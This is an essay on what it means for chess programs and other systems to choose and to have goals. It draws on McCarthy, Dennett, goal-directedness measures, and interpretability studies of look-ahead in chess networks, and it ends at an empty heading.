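At one move deep, the bonus should make no difference, because the search doesn't reach the position in which the opponent's king is exposed. With the bonus in place, searching deeper should make no difference either, because the position it uncovers now scores well. An experimenter who expected every change to alter the move would wrongly conclude that the program's choice doesn't depend on its scores, or on its search. The predictions can also be much more precise. At two moves deep, the program should switch from B to A at a bonus of 2.1. "The program is cautious" fits the original move equally well, but gives no reason to expect a switch at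 that number.

Sometimes the test shows that a system chose a good move for a bad reason. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* describes an early chess computer that spent an hour and a half on a composed puzzle and chose the correct and very surprising knight sacrifice. The sacrifice works because of a checkmate that seemed too deep for a machine of that time to find. A reader, Timm Deeg, moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer had not found the checkmate. It chose the sacrifice only to delay the promotion of an enemy pawn past the end of its search. When the machine ran for a whole night, it switched to a losing move. The extra information made its play worse, which can happen when more search removes one error and leaves others.

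The same method can identify the cause of a blunder. When the program that searches one move deep plays A and loses a knight, the cause is missing information, because the program would reject A under the same scoring rule if it searched one move deeper. If the program with the king bonus plays A and its attack usually fails, the cause is the evaluation. This program already examined the position after the knight capture, so repeating the search won't help.

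Berliner's trapped bishop is harder to classify, because a programmer could fix it either by making the program follow pawn threats as well as captures, or by making the scoring rule subtract points for a bishop that a pawn is about to trap. Both repairs work because a chess evaluation stands in for search that the program has no time to do. Even the king bonus would do no harm in a program that could search every line to the end of the game, since that program would never need to score an unfinished position. Whether a chess blunder comes from the information or the evaluation therefore depends partly on how far one could reasonably expect the program to search. Berliner made this kind of judgement about the pawn that White pushed too early. He thought that a search five moves deep could not be expected to find the better plan, and that the program lacked general knowledge about when a promotion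 can wait.

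## When the account is true of a system and when it merely fits

Anyone who is free to invent the scores can explain any behaviour as maximising a score. For example, a stone maximises a score that gives 1 point for lying still. Similarly, if an observer gives 1 point to whatever the program in the running example does and 0 to everything else, B is the best move, but A would have been the best if the program had played it.

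McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a general version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and show that for every deterministic system there is a goal and a set of beliefs that make its behaviour the only optimal behaviour. For example, the system might "believe" that doing anything other than what it actually does would make success impossible. So no record of a deterministic system's behaviour, however long, can show that the system isn't maximising something.

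Scores of this kind explain nothing, because the observer has to know the behaviour before writing them down. The explanation in terms of search and pawn values, by contrast, predicts moves that nobody has seen yet, such as the switch to A when the king bonus passes 2.1. This leaves open whether an explanation only has to predict well or must also describe how the system works.

### Prediction or mechanism

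The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises his view. Instead of describing the system's physical workings, an observer can take what Dennett called the intentional stance and treat it as an agent that does whatever would serve its goals if its beliefs were true. A club player who assumes that a chess engine wants to win can often predict its next move without knowing anything about its code, but assuming that a stone wants to lie still doesn't help anyone predict that it will stay where it is.

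The computer scientist Allen Newell made a similar proposal in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Engineers already described the same computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic gates and program code. Newell added a level above these that describes only what the system knows, what it can do and what its goals are. The one principle connecting these is that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The description leaves out how the system stores its knowledge or works out what to do. For a chess program, "knows" has to mean what the program has computed, not everything that follows from the rules.

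In his account of free will, McCarthy set a stricter test for choice, requiring a system to work out the consequences of several actions and select one by comparing them. A system that reacts directly to its situation doesn't choose in this sense, however well the reaction suits its goals. He thought almost all animal behaviour and much human behaviour was direct in this way, and that people often practise a skill to replace comparison with an automatic response.

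McCarthy's standard for beliefs and goals was much looser. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued, partly as a provocation, that even a thermostat has three possible beliefs about a room: that it is too cold, too hot or about right. Its one goal is to have the room about right. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but said they have the advantage of applying to thermostats of many designs, however they measure the temperature.

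McCarthy also listed what makes one set of ascribed beliefs better than another. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent and change sensibly as information comes in. Together with the system's goals, they should explain as much of its behaviour as possible. If two sets explain the same behaviour, the smaller one is better, so no beliefs should be ascribed to a stone.

He gave an example from his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat believed the water was cold. In fact a stuck valve kept the controller from shutting off the hot water. Thinking in terms of beliefs was useful because it gave him two specific faults to check, even though neither was the cause.

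A thermostat still fails McCarthy's test for choice. It turns on the heat when the temperature falls below a certain point, without working out what would happen if it left the heat off. Like the torpedo described earlier, it has a goal but no choice process.

### Look-up tables

An account can predict a tic-tac-toe program's moves without describing how the program chooses them. The usual program considers its possible moves and where they lead. But only a few thousand positions can arise, so a programmer could instead write a table that lists a move for each one. The two programs would play identically, so Dennett's test would give the same result for both. McCarthy thought that only the program that considers its moves has free will in his sense, so for him, whether a program has free will "depends on its structure and not just on its behavior".

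Someone might explain a game-playing program's move by saying "it played in the corner because any other move would have let the opponent win". If the program compares moves, this describes what happened before it moved. If it looks moves up in a table, the explanation may be true of whoever filled in the table, but the program never worked out what the other moves would lead to.

The difference shows when a programmer changes the game so that three in a row loses. The program that compares moves will play the new game well once the programmer reverses its scores for winning and losing. The other program has no scores to reverse, so it keeps making the old moves until someone builds a new table.

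McCarthy's other example was a set of chess programs by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, which played endings with five or fewer pieces from tables instead of looking ahead. Whether such a program passes McCarthy's test depends on what its table contains. If the table lists a move for each position, the program only has to read it. If the table lists the result of each position, as Deep Blue's endgame databases did, the program has to look up the position that each of its moves would produce and pick the move with the best result. This second kind of program passes because it compares the consequences of its moves, though only one move ahead.

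Nobody can read an animal's code, so McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf. The prize hits a baffle that deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. With only one baffle, the ape could learn which way to move the lever for each setting, so McCarthy suggested six baffles in a row, which can be set in 64 ways. The ape would practise on 32 of them. If it then succeeded on the other 32 without further trial and error, he thought it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape could predict the successive bounces.

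Memorising the first 32 settings would not help with the rest, and the chance of guessing 32 in a row correctly is about one in four billion. But an ape might still pass by finding a shortcut if, for instance, the result depends only on whether an odd or even number of baffles point left. The experiment can therefore rule out memorisation, but not every rule that works without following the prize.

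McCarthy also described evidence from inside an animal that would make him give up his view that frogs don't compare consequences. Suppose that part of a frog's brain responds differently to the tastes of different flies. He would change his mind if the frog saw two flies, this area responded as if the frog were tasting one and then the other, and the frog then consistently went for the tastier one.

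### Is the chess computer's choice dispensable?

Christian List uses a different test, on which a system has free will only if we cannot adequately explain its behaviour without viewing it as an agent that chooses between alternatives. He applies this to a chess computer that considers every legal move and plays the one that an objective function rates best. He accepts that this sounds like a choice. But he thinks we could explain the behaviour equally well without mentioning options or goals, by describing the computer as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that takes each position to the next. He concludes that calling the computer free would be "an over-interpretation", and says the same about a thermostat. McCarthy reached the opposite verdict on chess programs because they compare the consequences of their moves.

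List doubts his own argument in a footnote, where he writes that if we need the objective function to state the rule, we may not really have eliminated the idea of choice. This doubt seems right for chess. In the running example, the rule takes the current position to the one after B. To state the rule for all positions, we would have to either list them, which is impossible in practice, or say something like "make the move whose worst reply has the highest score", which is the original explanation without the word "choose".

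We can describe everything a thermostat does without the idea of choice. The rule "turn the heat on at one degree below the setting and off at one degree above" covers all of it and involves no comparison of options. So List's test, if applied strictly, seems to separate the thermostat from the chess program, although he groups them together.

List could reply that the program's code is a complete explanation with no agent in it. The code doesn't use the word "agent", but it lists the legal moves, scores the results and keeps the best. McCarthy's 1979 paper gives several reasons to prefer a description in terms of beliefs and goals even when the full code is available. The program's current state may be hard to observe, a simulation might be a billion times too slow, and the higher-level description often makes faults easier to find. These reasons show that such descriptions are useful, but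 List asks for more than usefulness.

List's test also makes whether a system counts as free depend on what other explanations people have found. A complicated system might count as free until a researcher discovered a simple mechanical description of it, even though the system had not changed. List calls his notion of free will pragmatic, so he may accept this. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know whether the system compared its options before it acted.

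### Strong chess without search

McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must compare consequences, because no table could be large enough. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a program can play without searching in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters.

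That network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though only 2299 against other programs. The table compares it with other players on 10,000 puzzles, where a player has to find the entire winning sequence.

| Player | Search | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | None | 56.1% |
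| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | None | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. In this respect the test resembles McCarthy's six baffles, but on a much larger scale.

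Playing without search is not the same as playing without comparing options. Ruoss and colleagues built three kinds of player:

- **Move prediction.** The network takes a position and outputs a move, having learned to copy Stockfish's choices. Seen from outside, this is a direct reaction to the situation.
- **Position scoring.** The network scores the position after each legal move, and the program plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This compares consequences one move deep.
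- **Move scoring.** The network takes a position together with a legal move and predicts the chance of winning. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

The player in the table used move scoring, which compares the available moves without working out the positions they lead to. McCarthy considered extending his account to systems that rank actions directly, but he was doubtful because he could not see how to represent a preference between actions except as a preference between their results. The move-scoring network learned to score moves from Stockfish's searches, so Stockfish had worked out the consequences in advance.

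The network's mistakes are good evidence of what drives its play. Whenever Stockfish had found a forced checkmate, the training data gave the move a 100% chance of winning, however long the checkmate would take. The network's scores therefore don't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, and in completely winning positions it sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game. It also receives only the current position, not the earlier moves, so it can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

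An explanation based on the network's actual scores and information predicts both mistakes. The scores explain the drifting, and the missing history explains the repeated positions. The explanation that the network wants checkmate and remembers the game fits most of its wins but predicts neither mistake.

### Looking inside Leela

A better test of McCarthy's conjecture is a strong network that outputs moves directly. Leela Chess Zero's policy network does this by assigning a probability to each legal move in a single pass. The full engine uses the network to guide a search, but the network also plays well alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a recent version as playing at grandmaster level without search.

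In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether an earlier version looks ahead internally. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each square of the board. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

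If the network looks ahead in this puzzle, it should store something important about h4 before it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers changed the position slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for a single square into a run on the original. Across all the puzzles, copying the activations for the destination of the player's second move had a large effect in the middle of the network, enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the destination of the first move and the square they had altered, would lower it only from 50% to 37%.

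They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the destination of the player's second move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on the activations of a network with random parameters.

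This is close to the evidence that McCarthy wanted from the frog. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though those of the fourth were faint. If these results hold up, a network that outputs moves directly may still pass McCarthy's test in some positions, and his conjecture may survive in a form he did not expect.

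The network's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the network's activations after each layer into a choice of move. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output favoured another. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they pushed the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

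Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's has a second output that estimates the game's result. Sandmann and colleagues compared its estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the move the network preferred. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move.

Leela has an evaluation and had looked ahead, but its policy network picked these quiet moves in a single pass, without scoring the positions they would lead to. The network's ranking of moves included a learned preference for safety that the evaluation did not share. So it would be wrong to say that Leela chose the moves because it rated their results more highly. That explanation would be more accurate for the full engine, whose search scores later positions before choosing a move.

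### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Suppose an observer of the running example sees only that the program plays B. The program may search two moves deep and count pieces in the usual way, or it may search one move deep with a scoring rule that subtracts three points for a knight that a pawn can capture. In the second case, A scores 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0 and B keeps its +0.2, so the program still plays B.

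An observer who knew how far the program searches could rule out many scoring rules, and one who knew the scoring rule could often work out the search depth. An observer who knew neither could explain the same moves by different combinations of the two. McGregor and colleagues note that this is true of agents in general, since inferring an agent's preferences from its choices requires knowing its beliefs, and inferring its beliefs requires knowing its preferences. The driver who took the side road may have heard about a traffic jam, or she may like the view.

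Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that the behaviour doesn't determine the reward, even if the observer knows exactly how the world works and the agent behaves optimally. A reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal, and many less trivial rewards also fit.

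In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered agents that may plan badly. The same behaviour can then come from an agent that perfectly pursues a reward or from one that perfectly avoids the same reward with its sign reversed. They argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. In a chess program, reversing every score and choosing the lowest instead of the highest only changes how the calculation is written. The problem is more serious with people. Someone who keeps smoking may value cigarettes more than health, or may value health more and fail to act on it, and these two people need different kinds of help.

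McCarthy was more optimistic, and compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a code. A codebreaker can rarely prove that a solution is unique, but hardly ever finds two different solutions unless the message is very short. He expected that two very different ways of ascribing beliefs to a system of practical interest would rarely be equally good. The comparison helps explain why people usually understand each other's goals well enough. But a codebreaker knows in advance what a sensible message looks like, and an observer likewise needs some idea, from a source other than the behaviour itself, of which goals and mistakes are plausible.

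### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to make Dennett's idea precise enough to calculate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a system that optimises some function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

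Here $b$ is the observed behaviour, which in their examples is the path of an object through a small grid. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the method uses a Solomonoff prior over goals, which gives simpler goals a higher probability. This makes a score that gives 1 point to whatever the system does less probable, since such a score is usually as complicated as a full list of the behaviour. But the result depends heavily on the choice of prior. McGregor and colleagues regard their theorem as a challenge for this approach, because every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some agent.

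MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $U$ is the goal expressed as a utility function, $D$ is a decision, $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ is the information the decision responds to, and $|D|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of model agents, one for each possible level of success at $U$. Each behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, so the models include no assumptions beyond the goal and how well the system achieves it. The formula takes the accuracy of the model that best predicts the system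 and subtracts the accuracy of random guessing.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. For a single decision like this one, a model agent selects each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal. With $\beta = \log 2$, the two options have weights of 2 and 0.5, so the model goes towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average log probability of a correct prediction is then

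$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Guessing at random gives $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because perfectly avoiding a goal counts under MEG as equally strong evidence of a connection with it as perfectly pursuing it.

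With this measure, the researcher can avoid the triviality problem by choosing which results count. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, so the researcher should choose something the actions affect, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

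One test of MEG used a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. Enlarging the target area lowered the agent's MEG for reaching it, even though the agent still behaved optimally. More ways of behaving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the target.

MEG depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish the tic-tac-toe program that compares moves from the one that reads a table. MacDermott and colleagues say that studying a system's internal workings could have advantages, but that the methods were still at an early stage.

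Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not include cheese the mouse can only eat tomorrow. Each version of the goal may give a different score. If there is a second mouse, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system.

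They also doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its parameters. The classifier did no better than chance.

This experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Rajcic and Søgaard draw from it. Their classifier was given only the raw parameters of each network. Jenner and colleagues read a single network's activations while it processed a known position, and could then change those activations and see whether the network's move changed. Ordinary experiments could also answer some of the questions about the mouse. One could swap the cheese for other food, or feed the mouse beforehand, and watch what it does.

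Their objection is strongest when an observer has only a limited record of behaviour and must guess which goals to consider. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this point, and warn that a low score may only mean the researcher measured the wrong thing. The objection is much weaker against the explanation of move B, because the −2.0 is a number in the program's memory, and if a programmer changes it to +0.5, the program plays A.

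## What it means that the system could have chosen otherwise

The program in the running example plays B every time it is given this position with the same settings. People still say that it could have played A, and the usual explanation of its move compares B with A as if both had been open. "It could have played A" can mean several different things. Most of them are true of this program even though it is deterministic, but some are equally true of objects that make no choices.

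### Legal moves

In the Computational Complexity post, David McAllester wrote that the idea of a computer simulating him seemed to clash with his feeling that his future actions were still open. He then thought of a chess program partway through its calculation. The outcome is already determined, but the program has several legal moves and is still working out where they lead. McAllester saw no difference between this and his own position when he has two options and hasn't decided. He concluded that being free is simply having options, and a deterministic computation can select one of them.

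If "the program could have played A" means that the rules of chess allow A, the claim is easy to check. But the rules allow A to anyone who has that position, including a program that reads its moves from a table and a child who moves pieces at random. Legality also doesn't fully answer the objection that a thrown rock would have options too. Nobody has written rules for rocks, but the rules of roulette let the ball land in any pocket, and the ball has no choice about where it lands. Legality can be too strict as well, since a driver could run a red light even though the law forbids it.

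McAllester describes the program as working out the consequences of its moves, which a roulette ball doesn't do, but his definition leaves this out. The difference is a good answer to the objection about the rock. However, it concerns how the program arrives at a move and has nothing to do with which moves are legal.

### What one part of the world can bring about

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, needed a definition of "can" because they wanted to build a program that decides what to do by reasoning about the results of the things it can do. Such a program must be able to show that it has alternatives without denying that it is a deterministic machine.

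"Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" models the world as a set of simple machines that send signals to one another. Each machine's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, we replace its outgoing signals with our own. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would eventually produce it, whether or not the machine would actually have sent that sequence.

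Their example, which McCarthy (2000) later worked through in more detail, has three parts. All of them start in state 0, and the states and signals are whole numbers that are never negative. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are the states of the parts, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the signals that parts 1 and 3 send to part 2, the rules are:

$$a_1(t+1) = a_1(t) + 1$$

$$a_2(t+1) = a_2(t) + s_1(t) + 2\,s_3(t)$$

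$$a_3(t+1) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_3(t) = 0 \\ a_3(t) + 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$s_1(t) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } a_1(t) = 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad s_3(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_3(t) = 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 1 in the first rule is a constant signal from part 2. The table shows the state of part 2 when the system runs normally and when we replace a single signal at time 0.

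| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Part 1 first sends 1 instead of 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Part 3 first sends 1 instead of 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Part 2 never enters state 1 in the normal run. Part 1 can put it there by sending 1 at the start, but doesn't. Part 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the first signal from part 1 raises part 2 to at least 2, and part 2's state never goes down afterwards. Part 3 has other unused abilities, such as making part 2 jump straight from 0 to 4.

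So "it can, but it won't" can be true of a completely deterministic system. What a part can do depends on its position in the system, because the test removes the part's own behaviour. A cleverer machine in part 3's place still couldn't put part 2 in state 1.

If we disconnect the chess program's output and send move A to the board instead, the game continues from the position after A, so the program could have played A. For longer plans against an unknown opponent, McCarthy and Hayes offer two versions of the definition. The first requires a single fixed sequence of outputs that succeeds whatever signals arrive from outside, while the second lets the outputs depend on those signals. Chess players use the second when they say that White can force checkmate, since White usually has no single list of moves that works against every defence but does have an answer to each one.

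But that standard has the strange consequence that a weak program, which looks only two moves ahead, can force a win in every position that is won in Zermelo's sense, because some other machine in its place would do so.

### Where to make the cut

McCarthy and Hayes noticed the same oddity with people and showed that it depends on where we disconnect the system. Suppose we control the movements of a man's joints. We can then sensibly ask whether he can fit through a hole, but we also have to say he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it.

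If we instead control the nerve signals to his muscles, he can no longer jump over the building, because his muscles aren't strong enough. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never tried, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

The boundary between the system that chooses and its surroundings can also be drawn inside the brain. McCarthy and Hayes imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the man's knowledge and tries to carry them out. With the boundary there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, though he could dial those digits if someone read them out.

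The weak chess program is in the same position as this man. It can play any of its thirty or so legal moves, one of which may begin a forced win, but it can't decide to play the winning move, because it hasn't computed which one that is. If we want "can" to reflect what a program is capable of finding, we have to leave its search intact and make the cut somewhere before it.

Even the organ of will does not account for every way people use "can". Someone who says "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings" knows how to leave. If the definition were narrowed repeatedly to cover such cases, a person would eventually be able to do only what he actually does, and the word "can" would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that there is no single best definition, and that people sometimes use two in one sentence. McCarthy gave an example in his later paper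 on free will: "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't, because . . . ."

A program that has lost a game needs to work out what would have happened if it had moved differently, so that it can change its procedures. These definitions give that question a definite answer by cutting the program's output at the moment of the mistake. McCarthy also pointed out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, in the sense of results they could bring about, and not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics. He later proposed that one situation is at least as free as another if every condition achievable by a single action in the second is also achievable by a single action in the first. For example, someone who drives to work instead of cycling gains the option of shopping on the way home.

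However, the definition doesn't distinguish systems that choose from systems that don't. Part 1 of the example follows a two-line rule and compares nothing, yet by this definition it can do something it won't do. A chess program that reads its moves from a table could have played A in the same sense as the searching program, because the test ignores how the output is produced. To apply the definition to a rock, we first have to decide what counts as its output. If we count its position at each moment, the definition implies that the rock can go anywhere, which is absurd.

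McCarthy and Hayes accepted that the answers depend on how we divide the world into parts. They imagined two Martians watching the people in a room. One treats each person as a part, while the other groups all the heads into one part and all the bodies into another. The first Martian could argue that each head interacts much more closely with its own body than with the other heads, which would be especially convincing when the meeting ended and the people went home. McCarthy and Hayes also argued that very few systems can be split into parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so a system that allows one such division is very unlikely to allow a different one. They concluded that our ordinary division of the world into people and things is almost certainly the right one. This reasoning supports treating a chess program as a separate part, but it also applies to a rock.

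### Two futures in the theory, one in the world

In his account of simple deterministic free will, McCarthy moved the alternatives inside the system. He wrote it in situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions, in which $\mathrm{Result}(a, s)$ is the situation that follows if someone performs action $a$ in situation $s$. A list of such results describes several possible futures, since it gives the outcome of each action without settling which action will occur. Two further formulas settle that:

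$$\mathrm{Occurs}(\mathrm{Does}(actor,\ \mathrm{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s)),\ s)$$

$$\mathrm{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Prefers}(actor,\ \mathrm{Result}(a_1, s),\ \mathrm{Result}(a_2, s)) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first formula states that the actor does whatever Choose selects. The second states that Choose selects the first action if the actor prefers its result, and otherwise the second. (If the actor is indifferent, the formula therefore selects the second.)

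McCarthy applied this to a man he called greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. In situation $S_0$, action $A_1$ would leave John with \$2 million and action $A_2$ would leave him with \$1 million. Someone who knew only these two results would have to treat both actions as possible. Adding John's preference and the two formulas implies that he does $A_1$.

John's choice is thus fully determined, but computing it with the second formula requires the result of $A_2$, the action he never takes. Likewise, the chess program has to compute −2.0 for A before it can reject A. McCarthy thought this also explained why people feel free, since they can observe the stage at which their brains have listed several actions but haven't yet selected one.

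The results in these formulas are simplified situations that the system uses to make its decision, not complete states of the world. The chess program, for example, uses a board position and a score and leaves out the room and the weather. A computer can easily store two of these simplified futures in memory, even though a deterministic world has only one complete future.

"The program could have played A" can mean that the program worked out where A led and would have played A if the comparison had come out the other way. Of all the meanings of "could", this one is the most closely connected to the explanation of move B. A programmer can check the first condition by finding A's score of −2.0 in memory, and the second by changing that score to +0.5 and seeing whether the program plays A. A rock doesn't meet the first condition because it has no representation of the other paths it might take.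 A program that reads a finished move from a table doesn't meet it either.

But a system's list of options may be wrong. Suppose the driver in the earlier example considered both roads and chose the main road, not knowing that the police had closed the side road. She made a real choice between two routes, but she could not have driven down the side road. A full account of what she could have done needs both McCarthy's formulas, which explain why she took the main road, and a cut between her and her surroundings at her hands and feet, which shows that the side road was closed to her.

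### States that a planner can reach

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI and rationality, asked what facts about the world make a sentence with "could" true. We can count three apples on a table, but no arrangement of particles seems to correspond to the claim that there could have been four. He thought the answer lay in how planning programs work.

One of the simplest kinds of planning program starts with an initial state, a goal, and a set of actions that turn one state into another. It builds a collection of states it has found a way to reach. For example, a program that starts in San Jose and already has a route to San Francisco can add Berkeley once it finds a road there from San Francisco. When the goal joins the collection, the program has a plan. It doesn't drive to San Francisco while planning, and it may never do so.

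The program has to treat its basic actions as available from the start, because it works out what else it can reach from those actions and their consequences. Yudkowsky suggested that the human brain keeps a similar record of what it can reach, and that this record feels like being able to do something. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take it to mean that only one action is possible, which seems to contradict this feeling. In his view, they have mistaken a feature of their own planning for a feature of the world.

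A planner can also rule states out. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone has to cover a 24-square board with 12 dominoes. If we colour the squares in two alternating colours, each domino must cover one square of each colour, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered. This "can't" differs from the sense in which a determined program can't play A. The domino player would fail whatever they chose, whereas only the program's own ranking of the moves prevents it from playing A.

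Yudkowsky recommended replacing "I could do X" with "I could do X if I wanted". Someone standing on a cliff could jump off if he wanted to, even if his brain ensures that he will never want to and it is therefore physically impossible that he will jump. These claims are consistent because what would happen if he chose to jump is a separate question from whether he will choose to.

He also argued that writing a decision program that directly outputs the only move it could possibly output saves no effort, because somebody must first find out which move that is. To find out, the program must suppose that it makes each of several moves and work out what would follow. He may have overstated this. The move-prediction network of Ruoss and colleagues outputs a move in a single pass, though it learned to copy moves that Stockfish had chosen by searching.

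A commenter called poke thought that "if I wanted" added nothing. By the same reasoning, someone who knew no astronomy might say that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit, and after learning some could still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to. This only means that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. The objection works against the bare conditional, which we could assert of anything. But Mars contains nothing we could identify as wanting to be elsewhere, so there is nothing we could alter to test the claim. The chess program does contain something of the kind, namely its score for A.

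In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that people could do many things that never enter their deliberations. Chess players are an extreme case. An International Master who commented on McAllester's argument recalled telling McAllester that he usually considered two or three moves in a position. It seems better to say that he could have played any of about thirty moves, in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, but chose between only two or three, than to say that he could have played only the moves he considered. When he overlooks the best move, the explanation is that he didn't consider it, not that he preferred another move.

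Yudkowsky also warned that "could" sometimes expresses uncertainty rather than ability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" expresses uncertainty, while "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" claims an ability that few people have. Observers of chess programs often use "could" to express uncertainty. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could calculate a program's move from its electronics, and someone with fewer resources who could do it by running the code on another computer. An ordinary chess player may only be able to rule out the disastrous moves and be left with two that the program might play. If the player knew the code, this uncertainty would disappear, but the program would still have the same options.

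### Choosing as a kind of computation

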